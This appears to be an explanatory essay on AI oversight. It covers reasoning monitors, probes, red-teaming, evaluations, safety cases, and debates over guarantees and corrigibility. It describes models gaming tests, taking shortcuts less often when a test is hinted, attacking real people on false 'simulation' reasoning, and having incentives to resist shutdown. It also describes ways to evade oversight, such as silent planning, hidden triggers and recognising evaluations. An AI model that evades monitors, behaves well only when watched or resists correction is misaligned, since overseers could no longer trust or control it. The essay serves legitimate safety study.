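Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have another model read it for signs of trouble. This relies on two absolute bounds on the agent's abilities: it cannot plan anything dangerous without writing the plan down, and it cannot keep the revealing parts out of what it writes.

Both bounds are weakening. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how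 often models omit things in ordinary use, without such instructions.

AISI acknowledges these limits in its *Technical primer* (2026), which warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

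Reading an agent's reasoning is still useful while the agent needs to write out long plans. But an agent without that need could do all its planning silently and write whatever reasoning would satisfy the reader.

An **interpretability probe** detects patterns of activity inside the model. Researchers record the model's activity as it processes, for example, honest and dishonest statements, and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. They can then raise an alarm if the dishonesty pattern appears when the model is in use. A related technique, representation engineering, also changes such patterns to alter the model's behaviour.

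Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work on systems with arbitrarily high performance, because it detects what drives their behaviour. That seems too optimistic for a worst-case guarantee. Dung and Mai themselves note that a model that becomes deceptive before researchers apply the technique may be able to evade it, and that training a model with the technique may teach it to deceive more effectively. The technique therefore needs an absolute bound on how much the agent can control its own internal activity. Researchers also have to label the examples, so a probe may miss kinds of dishonesty that they can't recognise.

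### Triggers that testers cannot produce

In red-teaming, people or other AI models search for inputs that make an agent misbehave. Adversarial training also penalises the agent for misbehaving on those inputs. Both methods can miss an agent that misbehaves only in situations the searchers can't create.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on research at OpenAI, gives the example of an agent that misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody had factored when the post appeared. The agent can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but the trainers can't find them, so they never see the bad behaviour. If someone publishes the factors later, the agent may encounter them in use and misbehave. A simpler agent could use the date as its trigger instead.

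If the agent really can't distinguish training from use, past behaviour does provide a statistical guarantee. Suppose it has behaved acceptably in *m* independent training steps, and every possible failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next *n* steps is then

*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

After a million clean steps, that is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps and 50% for the next million. Even with a perfect detection bound, developers would have to test an agent far more than they use it.

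The post proposes asking the searcher only to describe a dangerous situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then examines the agent's internals to judge how it would behave there. Nobody has to factor the number, but the overseer should be more capable than the agent, and its tools have to withstand deliberate deception. The post acknowledges that this replaces a bound on detection with a bound on the agent's capability relative to the overseer's.

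### Tests that the agent can recognise

Behavioural evaluations put a model in a realistic scenario and record what it does. AISI considers tests for misalignment much harder than tests of capability, because they have to show what a model will do, not just what it can do. A model that recognises the test may behave well only while it is being tested. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, for example, but this is evidence about real use only if the models would have behaved the same way outside a test.

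Recent models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

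The 96% figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often in real use. The danger arises if it suspects a test less often in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves on 10% of tasks when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.4% of all tests. If it suspects a test in only half of its real tasks, it will misbehave in 5% of real tasks, more than twelve times as often.

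Suspicion also matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

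One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a low rate of cheating in obvious tests will be much weaker evidence about newer models than about older ones.

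Models can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the evaluation again in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

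A model that treats people as simulated may be more willing to harm them, so developers can't solve the detection problem by making a model suspect a test everywhere in the hope that it will behave well. The invalid reasons also make written reasoning harder to monitor, because the reasons a model writes down may not explain what it does.

| Scheme | Bounded quantity | Kind of bound | Stated or implicit |
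|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Skill at producing errors that raters miss | Relative | Often implicit, though critics state it |
| Training on AI ratings | Lead over the rating model | Relative | Often implicit |
| Amplification | Abilities beyond those of the team that trains the agent | Relative | Stated, as part of the design |
| Recursive reward modelling | Skill at fooling raters who have AI assistants | Relative | Stated |
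| Stacked oversight | Capability gap at each step | Relative | Stated |
| Reading written reasoning | Ability to plan without writing, or to leave things out | Absolute | Stated |
| Interpretability probes | Control over internal activity | Absolute | Partly stated |
| Adversarial training and red-teaming | Ability to recognise situations that testers can't produce | Detection | Stated in theoretical work, often implicit in practice |
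| Behavioural evaluations | Ability to tell a test from real use | Detection | Increasingly stated |

### Safety arguments based on limited capability

AI companies combine several of these methods, but their overall case for safety can still depend on the agent's limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an absolute bound. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument could fail if these capabilities are stronger than the company believes, if they change suddenly as models grow, or if models recognise evaluations more often than it thinks.

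METR, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

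Control-style deployment aims to prevent harm even from a hostile model. Developers who use it likewise limit their case to models up to a tested capability. METR (2025) notes that an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage covered two named models, and covered future models only within a specified scope.

An argument of this kind no longer holds once models exceed the capability limit it assumes. Measuring how close they are to that limit is becoming difficult. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

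METR later had much more access when it examined the risk that AI systems would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

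## Should oversight aim for guarantees against any capability?

A safety argument based on an agent's limits no longer holds once the agent outgrows them, and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some want guarantees that hold at any level of capability, because nobody knows what future systems will be able to do. Others think a guarantee that holds up to a certain level of capability is enough for now, provided that each generation of AI systems can help people oversee the next. Still others think that developers have already failed if an agent is looking for a way past its overseer, and that they should aim to build agents that don't do this.

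### Guarantees that would last

Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and was until recently AISI's chief scientist, doubts that evidence from today's models will carry over to superintelligent ones. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Irving recalled Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built around 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after the team trained it to write poems, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving also pointed out that a Go program trained for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent, and then loses badly to strong players. Once models surpass their human raters, they could learn to exploit the raters in the same way.

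Developers can fix problems like these after noticing them, but Irving expects that some alignment mistakes will allow no second attempt. A mistake in capability training produces a weak model, which developers eventually notice and improve. A mistake in aligning a superintelligent model could let it take control. Irving illustrates the difference by supposing that each kind of mistake affects 20% of new superintelligent models. Over five models, developers would expect capability mistakes to produce one weak model. If the risks are independent, their chance of avoiding a takeover would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

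UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* likewise holds that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as empirical observations. The preference for proofs that relativise, and so allow for human judgment, is part of the same programme.

Irving and others founded the non-profit Resolution in 2026 to pursue this kind of theory on a large scale. It has since announced a $160 million grant, about a third of it conditional. Its theorems would be more modest than a proof against an unbounded adversary. It wants to show that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if developers use enough training time and data. It hopes to bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions, but doesn't aim to prove the result for neural networks.

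One objection is that such theorems may come too late and cover too little. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, and says nobody can yet prove that any oversight protocol works reliably at scale, even in a toy model of a superintelligent system that relies on rules of thumb. Resolution concedes that a full proof of safety is probably out of reach.

It replies that theory may now advance unusually fast, because AI systems are good at producing proofs and computers can check them. A failed attempt can also be useful, because developers who learn of a theoretical obstacle can avoid a training method before scaling it up. This hope is reasonable, but researchers found the best-known obstacle, obfuscated arguments, in experiments with human debaters, and theorists modelled it only afterwards.

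### Getting help from each generation

Supporters of bounded guarantees point out that nobody has to oversee a superintelligence yet. The immediate task is to oversee current models well enough to get useful safety research from them, which can then help people oversee the next models. A protocol with a weakness that no current model can exploit is good enough for this.

They would also rather test an overseer than extrapolate from weaker models. Once a new model exists, developers can train a copy of it to fool the overseer on tasks where they can check what it did another way. For example, the copy might try to write code that secretly deletes a marked file. If the copy never fools the overseer, the overseer is probably adequate for that model in that setting.

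This approach needs reliable measurements and no sudden jumps. Suppose that tests can understate a model's capability by *e*, and that capability can rise by *g* before the next test. The overseer then has to be good enough for an agent of capability

measured capability + *e* + *g*.

Nobody has a dependable bound on either quantity. METR's reviews suggest that *e* is getting harder to estimate, and a jump between generations would make *g* large. The test with the trained copy also overestimates the overseer's ability if the copy doesn't do its best.

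The strongest objection is that the help itself could be misleading even if no model is trying to sabotage it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) considers safety assessments that combine many research results. Researchers can't directly measure whether a future system is aligned, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how relevant the results are. The results are correlated because they share assumptions and methods, and because the AI agents that produce them share training data and weights. If researchers misjudge these correlations, the overall assessment can be catastrophically wrong even if every individual result is right. For example, ten honesty tests might all be accurate, but if they all use questions with known answers, they are weak evidence about honesty on questions nobody can check.

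People make correlated mistakes too, but AISI gives reasons to expect them to be a worse problem in AI systems. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. The remaining mistakes may not look like human ones, and some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate.

Supporters can reply that developers should give AI systems the research that is easiest to check. Resolution plans to do this by using proofs and experiments to screen out false progress. But it notes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and no proof checker can do that. It is not confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest.

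### An agent that doesn't look for a way out

Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is that designers should build advanced AI systems that never come into conflict with their operators. If a system has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make the system want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. If they don't want the system to use the internet, they should build one that wouldn't use it even with access.

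Yudkowsky argues that a system trying to escape is searching for a way out, and designers who rely on barriers are betting that it won't find one. They would have to anticipate every strategy that a possibly superhuman search might consider. He would still build the barriers, but only as a backup that nobody plans to need, like the containment building at a nuclear power station. As in the omnipotence test, the system should be safe even if the barriers fail.

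Yudkowsky calls implementing this principle a major open problem. An agent that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The same is true of almost any other goal. If designers remove the incentive in one place, it tends to reappear elsewhere.

Whether the principle is achievable may depend on what training does to AI systems. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of an October 2025 talk by Irving, describes two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Alignment is then a security problem, and a single weakness can be fatal. In "Basinland", some regions of behaviour act like drainage basins. If training starts close enough to a good one, further training and help from AI systems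 pull the model into it, so small errors don't matter and partial solutions can add up.

Irving doesn't know which description is right, and thinks the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy their systems. There is some evidence that good and bad traits come in clusters. Models trained to write insecure code also praised dictators, and OpenAI found that training models to behave well in some ways led them to behave well in others. This evidence makes a good basin more plausible, but all of it comes from models that are not superintelligent.

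The best objection to relying on dispositions is that developers could be in Basinland without knowing it, or wrongly believe they are. An agent that isn't looking for a way out behaves just like one that is looking and hasn't found it. In response, researchers could study how dispositions form instead of relying only on behaviour. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving suggested training a small model many times and saving perhaps 1,000 snapshots to map where training branches towards good or bad outcomes, then looking for signs that a branch is approaching. He expects this to improve understanding but not to provide full confidence.

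### How many goals can people and AI systems agree on?

An agent that shares people's goals has to learn them somehow, and this may be expensive even if it is fully cooperative. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers *N* agents, some of them human, who exchange messages about *M* objectives. They agree when, for every objective, any two of them give estimates of its expected value that differ by at most *ε*, with high probability. In the worst case, any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits at least proportional to

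*M* *N*² log(1/*ε*).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair of agents has to agree. With ten agents and *ε* = 1/1,000, the bound is about 1,000 bits per objective, ignoring constants. A million objectives would need about a billion bits, which is easy for computers but not for people.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but this follows from the formula only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every possible situation needs its own objective. For some natural kinds of protocol, the work required also grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. Agents that learn by sampling do worse still, since they can need exponentially many samples to find a rare danger. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a few objectives and concentrating tests on the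 situations that matter most for safety.

The main bound assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, and no adversary. Relaxing these assumptions should only make agreement harder. But the bound holds for objectives and initial beliefs chosen to make agreement difficult, and real human values may have enough structure to allow shortcuts. It also measures how hard it is to agree on goals, so it doesn't show whether an overseer could contain an agent that rejects them.

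### A proof of corrigibility and its assumptions

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five goals for a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In order of priority, the agent should wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. An agent that maximises a single reward may resist shutdown whenever continuing would earn more reward. In the proposed design, each goal has its own score, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores.

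The weights ensure that usefulness can't outweigh safety. If the weight on deference is *α*₁, waiting for approval adds *α*₁ to the agent's score and acting without approval subtracts *α*₁. The difference of 2*α*₁ is more than the agent could gain on the other goals by not waiting. Nayebi proves that, in a single-step game, an agent following any optimal policy waits, tells the truth and leaves the off-switch working. This holds at any level of intelligence, but it assumes that the agent has these goals and that the scores measure the right things.

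A second theorem covers several steps and allows small errors in learning and planning. It requires the safety margin of each goal to exceed

2*B*ₘₐₓ *γ*/(1 − *γ*),

where *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest total score possible in one step. The discount factor, *γ*, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with one now. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than that goal's weight, *α*₄, while *B*ₘₐₓ is more than 4*α*₄, because all four safety goals have at least that weight. The condition therefore requires *γ*/(1 − *γ*) < 1/8, or *γ* < 1/9, whatever weights the designer picks. Such an agent hardly cares about anything beyond its next step.

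The bound on the chance of failure over *T* steps also contains a factor larger than (1/*γ*)^(*T*−1). For ten steps, this factor is more than 9^9, or about 390 million, so the theorem is informative only for very short tasks or extremely small errors.

Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation. But Irving's doubts about current methods concern generalisation. The theorems show which goals would make an agent safe under certain conditions, but not how to train an agent to have those goals or check that it has them.

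### What the disagreement turns on

If developers could measure capability reliably before deploying a model, bounded guarantees might be enough for a long time. They could use each method up to its known limit and stop there. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* accepts that methods with a known breaking point are useful. But developers would also have to stop when their measurements became unreliable, even if no test had shown any danger.

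Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can verify good dispositions without adversarial tests. One such test trains a copy of a model to fool its overseer, which deliberately runs the kind of search that Yudkowsky thinks nobody should run. The risk is small with a weak model but grows with capability. Without such tests, developers would have to rely on theory or on examining the model's internals, and neither can yet establish that a model isn't searching for ways to evade oversight.

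The remaining question is how much worst-case protocols reduce the usefulness of AI agents. Irving expects that training methods that work for alignment may be two to ten times slower than those that don't. Companies might accept slower training during a temporary pause but would find it hard to accept in a race, so whether oversight should aim for these guarantees depends partly on whether governments can coordinate a slowdown.

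How much oversight interferes with an agent's work also varies by task. Tether's fixed rules blocked few harmless coding runs, while Ray's stricter gate, which relied on an AI judge, blocked most of an agent's calls. Where a fixed rule is enough, there is little reason to settle for a bounded guarantee. For work that somebody has to judge, such as safety research, bounded guarantees are often the only ones available.
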